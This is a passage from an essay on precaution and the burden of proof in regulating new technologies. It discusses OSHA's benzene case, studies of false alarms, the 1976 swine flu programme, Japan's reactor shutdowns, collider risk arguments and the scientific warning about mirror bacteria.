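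Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, although it could use cautious assumptions and did not need anything close to scientific certainty.

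Under this standard, OSHA had to show that there was probably a significant risk, but that risk could be as small as a one-in-a-thousand chance of cancer, so OSHA didn't have to show that a worker would probably get the disease.

Even so, requiring a significant risk to be more likely than not can lead to strange results, because it ignores how large the risk would be if it were real. Suppose scientists are 60% confident that one solvent kills one worker in a thousand and 20% confident that a second kills one in ten, and they think each is otherwise harmless. Only the first solvent meets the test, even though among a thousand workers it would be expected to kill 0.6 people and the second 20.

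In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the ruling left workers to bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The justices who supported the result did so for different reasons. Justice Lewis Powell thought OSHA had not met its burden of proof at 10 parts per million. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, he would also have required a regulation's costs to be reasonably related to its expected benefits. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law journal comment, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing".

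OSHA later applied the test to dust in cottonseed oil mills, according to a US Department of Justice court brief. All the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological activity similar to that of the dust in cotton textile mills. They all recommended medical checks on the workers, partly to gather the evidence for an accurate estimate of the risk. In 1985 OSHA concluded that there was not enough evidence that the dust posed a significant risk and that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce it. The similarity to textile mill dust was therefore not enough to lower the limits, although the European judges in the Alpharma case accepted a good analogy as sufficient.

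If the EU banned the glass-flake coating because of the mouse study, its lawyers would have to show that experts had assessed the study carefully and found grounds for concern. Under the benzene test, an American agency would also have to estimate how much people near the roofs breathe in and show that this dose probably creates a significant risk. Nobody has measured that dose, so the agency would lose. But the benzene test comes from a workplace safety statute, and other American laws set different standards.

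### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. A party with the burden of production must supply enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider the question. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the decision-maker is still unsure at the end.

The same side doesn't have to bear both burdens. A regulator could require Carla to produce some evidence that the coating is dangerous. Once she produced the mouse study, the regulator could require the maker to persuade it that people below the roofs breathe in too little of the coating to be harmed. If months of air sampling left the matter unclear, the maker would lose, but if Carla had produced nothing, the maker would never have had to do the sampling.

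People who argue about reversing the burden often overlook this division. Anyone with a vague worry could force a company to prove its technology safe, as critics imagine, only if the worried person had no burden of production. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden. Those who want to restrict an activity would supply some evidence that it might do serious or irreversible harm, and those who want to carry it on would supply certain information about it.

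The burden of persuasion seldom matters much for an old technology, because the evidence usually settles whether it is dangerous. With a new technology, the regulator is often still unsure after reviewing the evidence, so the outcome may depend on who must persuade her.

### Licensed until safe, or sold until dangerous

Medicines are the clearest case of the maker bearing both burdens. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/82 and Directive 2001/83* (2001), a company applying to sell a veterinary medicine must show that its benefits outweigh its potential hazards, or the authorities must reject the application. They should also refuse a medicine if there is too little proof that it works. The company doesn't have to show that the medicine is harmless, because the law treats harm and effectiveness as meaningful only in relation to each other.

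Most products in Europe can go on sale without the producer first showing that they are safe. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the European Commission's guidelines, explains that consumers and their associations must usually demonstrate that a product is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Officials taking a precautionary measure may place the burden of proof on the producer, but only case by case. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts don't think the precautionary principle itself requires reversing the burden of proof.

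Who must supply the evidence matters most when nobody has done any research, because an untested medicine stays off the market while an untested roof coating can be sold and used on houses.

### For and against reversing the burden

The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that a maker who can't sell without evidence has a strong reason to get it. Arcuri points out that if the law treats the product as safe until someone proves otherwise, the maker may deliberately avoid finding out, since a test can only hurt sales. The maker also knows what is in the product, has the money to test it and expects to profit from it. The residents who might breathe the flakes are in a much worse position to do the research, because each has a small stake and no laboratory.

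The European Union's REACH rules on chemicals try to make industry supply this information. Luján and Todt report that, according to critics, examining each chemical separately does little to reduce the overall uncertainty about some 30,000 substances. These critics would rather group similar chemicals and test the groups roughly. Moving the burden to companies ensures that somebody supplies evidence, but regulators still have to decide what evidence would be most useful.

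The best-known argument against reversing the burden of proof is that nobody can prove absolute safety. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Hathcock (2000), who worked for the Council for Responsible Nutrition, an industry group, says it is impossible to prove that new food ingredients are safe. But drug licensing doesn't require proof of absolute safety, and companies regularly meet the lower standard it sets.

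A better argument is that showing safety even up to some threshold can require very large and long studies. Suppose a product injures a proportion *p* of the people who use it. The chance that a study of *n* people finds no injuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*. To be fairly confident that the risk is below one in 1,000, a company must follow about 3,000 people without seeing an injury. For a risk below one in 100,000, it must follow about 300,000. In either case, the study must last long enough for the injury to develop. By contrast, a few cases of a rare and distinctive disease may be enough to show that a product is dangerous.

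Some safe products will never reach the market because their makers can't pay for such studies. Nobody sees the people who would have benefited, so regulators rarely get blamed for this kind of false positive. The burden also tends to fall on new products, while old ones stay on sale untested. If white paint had never gone through the tests that the glass flakes must pass, reversing the burden of proof might keep the more dangerous of the two on the market.

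These objections are strong unless the harm could be severe and the maker could learn a lot about it from a cheap test. For the coating, air sampling costs little compared with re-covering thousands of roofs, so the maker should do it before selling the product for homes. The regulator should say beforehand what level of flakes in the air would be acceptable. Otherwise opponents could respond to every clean result by asking for another test, and the maker would face the impossible demand that Hathcock described.

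## What does the record of past warnings show?

Some researchers studying past warnings have collected cases of dangers that officials ignored, and others have looked for precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

### Warnings that officials ignored

*Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection of ignored warnings. The European Environment Agency published the first volume in 2001. Experts wrote histories of 14 hazards, and the editors drew 12 lessons for decision-makers. Besides asbestos, the hazards included benzene, mad cow disease, the gases that damage the ozone layer, DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, and a ship paint that caused sex changes in sea snails. A second volume followed in 2013.

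The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes histories like that of asbestos as a kind of "inductive evidence" that societies should regulate differently. These histories are good evidence that officials have sometimes waited too long to act, with terrible consequences.

But the editors wanted to know whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm, so they chose hazards that had done harm. A collection of house fires in which the owners ignored the smoke alarm would show that ignoring an alarm can be fatal, but not how often an alarm means a fire. A researcher would need all four kinds of case in this table to find that out.

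| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Officials acted | Harm averted or reduced | False positive |
| Officials did not act | False negative, as with asbestos | An alarm that most people forget |

Successful precautions are easy to overlook because the harm they prevent never occurs. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on these gases prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Critics of regulation have nevertheless listed damage to the ozone layer as a false alarm.

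People can use the same reasoning to excuse a bad warning, since they can credit the precaution whenever nothing happens. To tell a bad warning from one that prevented harm, researchers need evidence of what would have happened without the precaution, such as measurements of how the gases destroy ozone.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation, most of them from a handful of publications.

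They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had responded to a suspected risk with a measure such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence showed that the activity did not pose that risk. The evidence had to show this with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more. A decision to study the risk further did not count as a measure. To judge the evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, then journal articles.

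Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

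Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and suggest that some industry groups deliberately exaggerate over-regulation. Their review shows that critics' lists of false positives are unreliable, since seven times as many of the cases were real risks as were false positives. But the result depends heavily on how they defined a false positive, so it doesn't show that false positives are rare.

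In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the original study's authors later withdrew their support for its findings. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner don't count the case as a false positive. This is reasonable in a study of regulators' mistakes, but the case belongs in a count of how often warnings are wrong.

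Their category of real risks also includes warnings that may have been exaggerated. Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A government programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. This harm makes acid rain a real risk, but it doesn't show that every prediction about dying forests was accurate.

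In the largest category, the evidence wasn't good enough to rule out harm. These cases include mobile phones, genetically modified organisms, and a suspected link between nightlights and leukaemia. Confirming a false positive requires high confidence that the product is harmless, which is hard to reach for the same reason that makers find it hard to prove their products safe.

The next table shows how much these choices matter. It leaves out the 13 cases about overlooked risks and trade-offs and compares the rest with the 28 real risks.

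| What counts as a false alarm | False alarms | Real risks | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four confirmed cases | 4 | 28 | 13% |
| Also every alarm without regulation | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Also every case with uncertain evidence | 47 | 28 | 63% |

The last two figures are upper limits, since some of the added cases may be real dangers. Even a precise figure would cover only the cases that critics chose to complain about. The number of false positives on this list is also not comparable to the number of false negatives in *Late lessons*, because the researchers searched for each kind separately.

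### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Two of the four confirmed false positives were warnings about nature rather than technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant more corn, because it expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight came back but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

The other was swine flu. In January 1976, as Hansen and Tickner recount, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of flu similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists had noticed that new strains tended to appear at low levels late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. They knew of no new strain that had failed to cause a major epidemic.

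In March, most members of a committee advising the US Center for Disease Control wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. By some accounts, the Center's director discussed this with a few colleagues during a break and rejected it, because too many people could fall ill before the vaccine reached them. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million, and later said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

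Two studies then suggested that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers; four developed minor symptoms and two had none. An American study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. The programme's scientists knew about the British results but went ahead.

About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the 1976 swine flu vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths. It had affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The swine flu epidemic that the programme was meant to prevent never came. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation.

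The decision could have been right even though the forecast was wrong. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million was worthwhile at any probability above 135/3,900, or about 3.5%. On those figures, officials would be right to act on a 5% chance, even though 19 out of 20 such alarms would be false. So a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself show that officials are too cautious.

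This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which are the best argument for storing it, as one member wanted. Making the vaccine cost money, but it could cause side effects only if it was injected. Delay was a serious worry because a flu epidemic had arrived early in 1957, when only about a quarter of the doses had been given. But officials could have sent the vaccine to local clinics and held it there. The case for waiting was even stronger once the British results came in.

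### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Precaution can also go wrong when the danger is real, if the measure does more harm than it prevents. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and within 14 months Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised the price of electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident.

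*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* gives the full analysis, using data from 2007 to 2014 on 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. Electricity prices rose by different amounts in different regions, largely because some had relied on nuclear power much more than others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region but only 15% in Chugoku, which had got 3% of its electricity from nuclear plants. The economists used these differences to separate the effect of prices from other changes after the earthquake.

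They found that a 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3%. Very cold weather raised the death rate more when electricity was expensive, presumably because people heated their homes less. They found no such effect in hot weather. From these results they estimated 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, or more than 4,500 if the rest of the country had the same weather and responded the same way.

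By comparison, the economists cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. The link between prices and deaths is believable because it appears only in freezing weather and mainly in deaths from heart and circulatory disease. The national total is less certain because much of Japan may be warmer or colder than the cities.

Closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths another accident might have caused, not with those from the accident that had already happened. If another accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, the shutdown would have needed to prevent more than three of them in four years to make up for 4,500 deaths. If it would have killed 45,000, removing a 10% chance of one in those four years would have been enough.

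Neidell and colleagues acknowledge that the next accident could kill more people than Fukushima did. A full comparison would also include the land people had to abandon and the air pollution from fossil fuels. Even so, the study is strong evidence that Japan's precaution did great harm, perhaps avoidably, since the government could have subsidised heating in winter.

Hardly anyone would have noticed these deaths without the statistics, because death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause. The deaths also wouldn't appear in a count of false positives, because reactor accidents are a real risk.

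### What a random sample can change

Many people believe that Europe regulates more cautiously than the United States. One version of this claim, published in The Regulatory Review, is that American rules were generally stricter from 1960 to 1990 and European rules have been stricter since. The political scientist David Vogel made the same argument in a 2012 book, based on a selection of cases.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, had already tested the idea on a random sample of 100 risks. They gathered nearly 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, removed duplicates, risks from other regions, and entries such as "friend does not appreciate a gift", and drew the sample from the remaining 2,878. For each risk, they scored how strictly Europe regulated it compared with the United States in every year from 1970 to 2004.

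*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports no significant average difference in precaution between Europe and the United States over the period, and only a modest shift toward greater European precaution after about 1990. For about a third of the risks, the two sides were equally precautionary throughout. For another fifth, one side was always stricter, and it was almost as likely to be Europe as the United States. Only 5% of the risks followed Vogel's pattern, in which the two sides swapped places.

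Europe became more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more precautionary about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism. Which of the two appears to have grown more cautious therefore depends on which risks are examined.

The sample has weaknesses, though they are much less serious than the problem of choosing cases to fit a story. Most of the lists came from academic studies of how people perceive risk, and far more of the entries concerned the United States than Europe. Every risk also counts equally, so a big change in climate policy counts no more than a change in the rules for a minor workplace hazard.

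A similar method could show how often warnings about technology come true. Researchers would draw a random sample of warnings published in, say, 1980 and find out what happened to each. None of these studies did that, so the record provides no base rate to support either the claim that most such warnings are false alarms or the claim that most come true.

### Whether past false alarms discredit a new one

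Mistaken warnings about other products are a reason to doubt a new warning only if it depends on similar evidence. Yet people who have never seen a count of true and false warnings still argue that the new one must be wrong because earlier ones were. Ruth's mistake about heat pumps has no bearing on the glass-flake coating, but the saccharin warning has some bearing on Carla's mouse study because both rely on tests in rodents. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and most scientists later concluded that it doesn't have this effect in people. To judge the mouse study, a regulator would want to know how often lung injuries in rodents have also appeared in people, which is a much narrower question than how often warnings come true.

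The blogger Scott Alexander argues that if a danger begins at some unknown point, careful people will warn before reaching it, so several of their warnings may come too early. Similarly, every year that Fidel Castro survived proved somebody's prediction of his death wrong, but gave little reason to think that he would live forever. Alexander's essay opposes what he calls the generalised anti-caution argument, which seems stronger when people have warned repeatedly about the same danger. In one of his examples, people worry about AI systems trained with 10²³ calculations, then ten times as many, then a hundred times as many, and each turns out to be safe. Critics conclude that the worriers are oversensitive, even though warnings like these are what he would expect from careful people.

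The best reply is that failed warnings should still count as some evidence. Suppose a patient is due to receive ten doses of an experimental drug, each larger than the last. One doctor is 90% sure that the drug will become toxic at some point, and thinks this is equally likely at each dose. A second doctor puts the chance of toxicity at only 10%. Bayes' rule gives these results after each harmless dose.

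| Safe doses so far | First doctor: a later dose will be toxic | First doctor: the next dose will be toxic | Second doctor: a later dose will be toxic | Second doctor: the next dose will be toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% | 1% | 1% |

After nine safe doses, the first doctor should be much less sure that the drug is dangerous, so the critics are right that the failures matter. But she should be about five times as worried about the tenth dose as she was about the first. The second doctor has no reason to be more worried about the tenth dose than the first.

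So they can't settle their disagreement by pointing to the safe doses, because it depends on whether they had good reason to expect a toxic one. With drugs they usually do, since nearly every drug is toxic in a large enough amount. There was also good reason to expect Castro's death, since everyone dies. Alexander's argument is a good defence against dismissing a warning too quickly, but it doesn't show that the danger exists, since people who keep predicting the end of the world can also use it each time the date passes.

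How likely the person giving the warning said the harm was also matters. If a doctor says that each dose has a 10% chance of being toxic, nine safe doses in a row are unsurprising, with a probability of about 39%. If she puts the chance at 60% each time, the probability of nine safe doses is about 0.03%, and her colleagues should stop trusting her estimates.

They can learn more by testing the patient's blood than by counting the doses he has survived. If every test is normal, the next dose is probably less dangerous than the first doctor fears. If the tests show more liver damage after each dose, she should stop the doses, even though all her earlier warnings were wrong.

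## What does a good argument that a technology could be catastrophic contain?

A doctor can use blood tests between doses to catch a drug's harm early, because a drug usually damages the liver before it kills the patient. If a technology might wipe out humanity in a single accident, there may be no such warning, so people have to judge the argument that it is dangerous before anything has gone wrong. Physicists have faced this problem with particle colliders, and biologists with mirror-image bacteria.

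### Colliders and cosmic rays

A collider smashes beams of particles together at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study the debris. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of how courts should handle such fears, people worried in 1999 that the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island might create a black hole. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes two other fears. One is that a collision might create a strangelet, a speck of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary matter lacks, which might convert every atomic nucleus it met until it had consumed the Earth. The other is that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and that this change would spread at the speed of light and make life impossible.

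The main argument that colliders are safe relies on cosmic rays, which are fast-moving particles from space. They have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a moon, they would probably have destroyed the Moon long ago. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* uses the Moon's surface and interstellar space as two natural experiments.

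The second experiment is needed because natural collisions differ from artificial ones. Debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon keeps moving very fast and may pass through without reacting, while debris from two beams meeting head-on can be much slower and so has more time to do damage. A group of physicists dealt with this problem for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets down, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. The group used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

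In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. Observers can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. But RHIC had already been running for five years, and none of its experts had noticed the gap in its safety argument.

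With the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), people worried mainly about black holes. Physicists expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, but they had never observed this happening. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore offered three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail:

1. Several different theories imply that such black holes decay rapidly.
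2. If they didn't decay, the ones made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them, and it is still here.
3. If they neither decayed nor kept a charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would already have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) uses similar reasoning and concludes that these black holes "present no conceivable danger". If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a million. The errors probably aren't fully independent, since the arguments share some physics, but three arguments are still much better than one.

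### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. The physics may support that figure, but nobody should be that confident that the collider is safe, because physicists make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ times.

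Ord and his co-authors turned this thought into a formula. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Its readers think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report's argument fails, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000.

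| | Chance of this case | Risk in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 9,999 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| The argument fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the risk in the report. For a disaster that would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, this raises the expected number of deaths from 6.5 to about 650. Nearly all the risk comes from the second row, so the total would be almost the same even if the report's estimate were 10⁻⁴⁰.

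Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that arguments fail at least this often. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in the leading ones. The strangelet calculation needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. High stakes don't guarantee accuracy either. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. The explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

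The risk if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of it, but they think it would be overly bold to put it below 0.15% without a substantive argument. This seems too pessimistic. A physicist who finds a wrong exponent in the strangelet calculation has lost a reason to think the collider is safe, but the error isn't evidence that the collider will destroy the Earth. She might reasonably put the risk given that error at one in a million, which would make the total risk about 1 in 900 million. Still, somebody has to defend whichever number is used, and a safety report that gives only the first term of the formula contains no such defense.

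Some people object that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection as "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues reply, much as Hansson does to mere-possibility arguments, that without a plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it. The people who feared colliders had at least described a mechanism.

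### Warnings can fail too

The formula also applies to arguments that a technology is dangerous. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one.

Suppose a campaigner argues that a technology has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it isn't. The reader's estimate should be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 46%. A second reader, who would also fall back on 1% but gives the argument only a 1% chance of being sound, should estimate about 2%. The two readers differ only in how likely they think the argument is to be sound, so they can settle their disagreement only by examining it.

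A long argument can be weak even when each step is likely to be right. If a warning depends on ten steps, and each is 90% likely to be right given the ones before it, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. But this calculation applies only if the catastrophe requires every step. If several routes lead to the same harm, the total risk is higher than the risk from any one of them.

### The warning about mirror life

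Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. None exists, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article by 38 scientists in *Science*, estimates that making one is at least a decade away.

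Biologists were once attracted to mirror life because it seemed safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that George Church and Ed Regis proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a contained system that would neither interact with other life nor affect it. But if a mirror bacterium can't interact with other life, the things that normally kill bacteria may not be able to attack it. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to a workshop on mirror life, says that a letter in *Science* made this point in 1992. Church later signed the 2024 warning, as did other researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria. By their own account, most of the signatories were sceptical at first.

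Their argument has three main steps:

1. **Food.** Some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on them. A mirror version could therefore grow in many natural environments, including inside animals. Engineers could also give it the ability to digest ordinary sugar.
2. **Infection.** Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, cells had trouble cutting up mirror proteins to display the pieces to the immune system, and the proteins did not reliably provoke antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in people, other animals and plants.
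3. **Spread.** The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work on them. The bacteria could spread like an invasive species with few enemies, and evolve as they went.

The paper also argues that the obvious safeguards are unreliable. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist outside the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, or somebody might remove the dependence on purpose. Laboratories with the highest containment still have accidents. Doctors might be able to treat people with drugs, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. Scientists might release mirror viruses to attack the bacteria, but according to the group's technical report, quoted by Micah Hanks in The Debrief, these "would have little realistic prospect" of averting large and irreversible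 harm.

The article gives no probability. It states that its analysis is necessarily uncertain and "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* quotes a co-author, the biochemist Michael Kay, as saying that the group lacks the information to estimate the risk definitively.

They recommend that governments ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also want to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they recommend no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules that aren't steps toward a bacterium, since these could make long-lasting medicines. They also want most research on synthetic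 cells to continue.

### What reviewers have said about it

*Microbial Primer* explains that the innate immune system, which detects infections first, would probably miss most mirror bacteria. The adaptive immune system is more flexible, and its antibodies should in principle be able to bind to mirror bacteria, but it might never receive the signal to start producing them.

In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) cite an experimental anthrax vaccine that produced antibodies against a coating made of a mirror-form amino acid. They conclude that mammals would not be "completely defenseless" against mirror microbes. But this response did not involve T cells, which normally help produce antibodies, and they think relying on it for survival would not be ideal.

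Mirror bacteria might also be less able to cause disease than ordinary bacteria. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's summary of a British expert meeting, notes that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also prevent it from invading cells. Nobody knows which effect would matter more. The experts said the bacteria might still do harm just by growing and consuming oxygen and nutrients. They thought mirror organisms that live on sunlight were arguably the greatest threat, because they would need no outside source of food.

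The British experts also said that some current antibiotics could eliminate escaped mirror life in an infected patient. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that only a few existing antibiotics are likely to work, those that have no handedness or come as a mixture of both mirror-image forms. Both documents say that treating whole ecosystems would be impossible.

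The reviewers have weakened some steps of the argument without refuting it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a summary of a two-day American workshop, reports one speaker's judgement that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. Participants listed open questions, such as whether mirror organisms could compete for food and whether natural predators would eat them. According to background material on the National Academies website, the body might be able to make antibodies against mirror cells, but nobody has done the experiments.

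Researchers can do many of these experiments without creating a mirror bacterium, for example by injecting animals with mirror proteins. Imperiale and Casadevall also point out that if mirror microbes already live somewhere on Earth, which they stress nobody has shown, the rest of life may be able to cope with them.

Reviewers also disagree about how much benefit would be lost under a ban. The *Science* article describes the benefits of mirror bacteria as limited, because chemists can make mirror molecules by other means. The British experts pointed out that chemists can't yet make some promising mirror molecules in large quantities, and that a mirror organism could produce them. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, notes that one speaker presented estimates of the economic gains from new drugs and materials such as mirror silk. Imperiale and Casadevall considered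 the benefits and found that the risks far outweigh them.

The ban on creating mirror bacteria would give up little at present. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that no one is thought to be trying to make one now. Suppose someone gives each of five uncertain steps in the argument an even chance, so that all five hold about 3% of the time. By the threshold *p* > C/L, the ban is worthwhile if what it gives up is worth less than 3% of the loss it would avert. The ban easily passes this test when the loss is a large part of life on Earth and what it gives up is a cheaper way of making some medicines.

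Restricting the early steps toward a dangerous technology takes a stronger case than restricting the technology itself. Some scientists want to ban the mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins, because it might lead to a self-replicating cell. But many technical hurdles may remain between the ribosome and such a cell, and the ribosome would be useful for making drugs. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, a GESDA adviser, argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping rules meant to anticipate every danger.

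Official bodies have mostly supported the warning about mirror life. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create mirror organisms. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States start work on laws and treaties now because they take so long.

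These endorsements are less independent than they look. Two of the twelve participants in the British meeting had signed the *Science* article. The fund that requested the American workshop has eleven of the article's authors on its advisory committee, and WHO's document relies heavily on the article. Imperiale and Casadevall were not among the authors, so their agreement counts for more. Some of the authors argued against a project they had once hoped to pursue, so they were less likely to be protecting their own research.

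### A checklist

These two cases, together with the earlier arguments about precaution, suggest eight standards for a claim that a technology could be catastrophic.

| What the argument needs | Where the standard comes from | Fear of colliders | Warning about mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated harm | Sandin's definition of a precaution | Destruction of the Earth | Lethal infections in many species |
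| A mechanism | Steel's knowledge condition | Described, but it needs several unlikely things to be true | Described step by step, with some experiments |
| Why safeguards would fail | Adamala and colleagues | Weak, since nature seems to have run the test already | Strong for ecosystems, weaker for individual patients |
| Reasons that don't condemn every technology | Manson's objection | Yes | Yes, since it spares mirror molecules |
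| Observations that would count against it | The Pfizer judgment | Yes, and astronomers have made them | Yes, but few researchers have looked |
| An answer to the strongest objection | Ord and colleagues, who propose teams of critics | For the Moon, but not for dense stars | Partial, on the immune system |
| Scrutiny by people with no stake | Ord and colleagues, on bias | Little, since particle physicists did most of it | Some |
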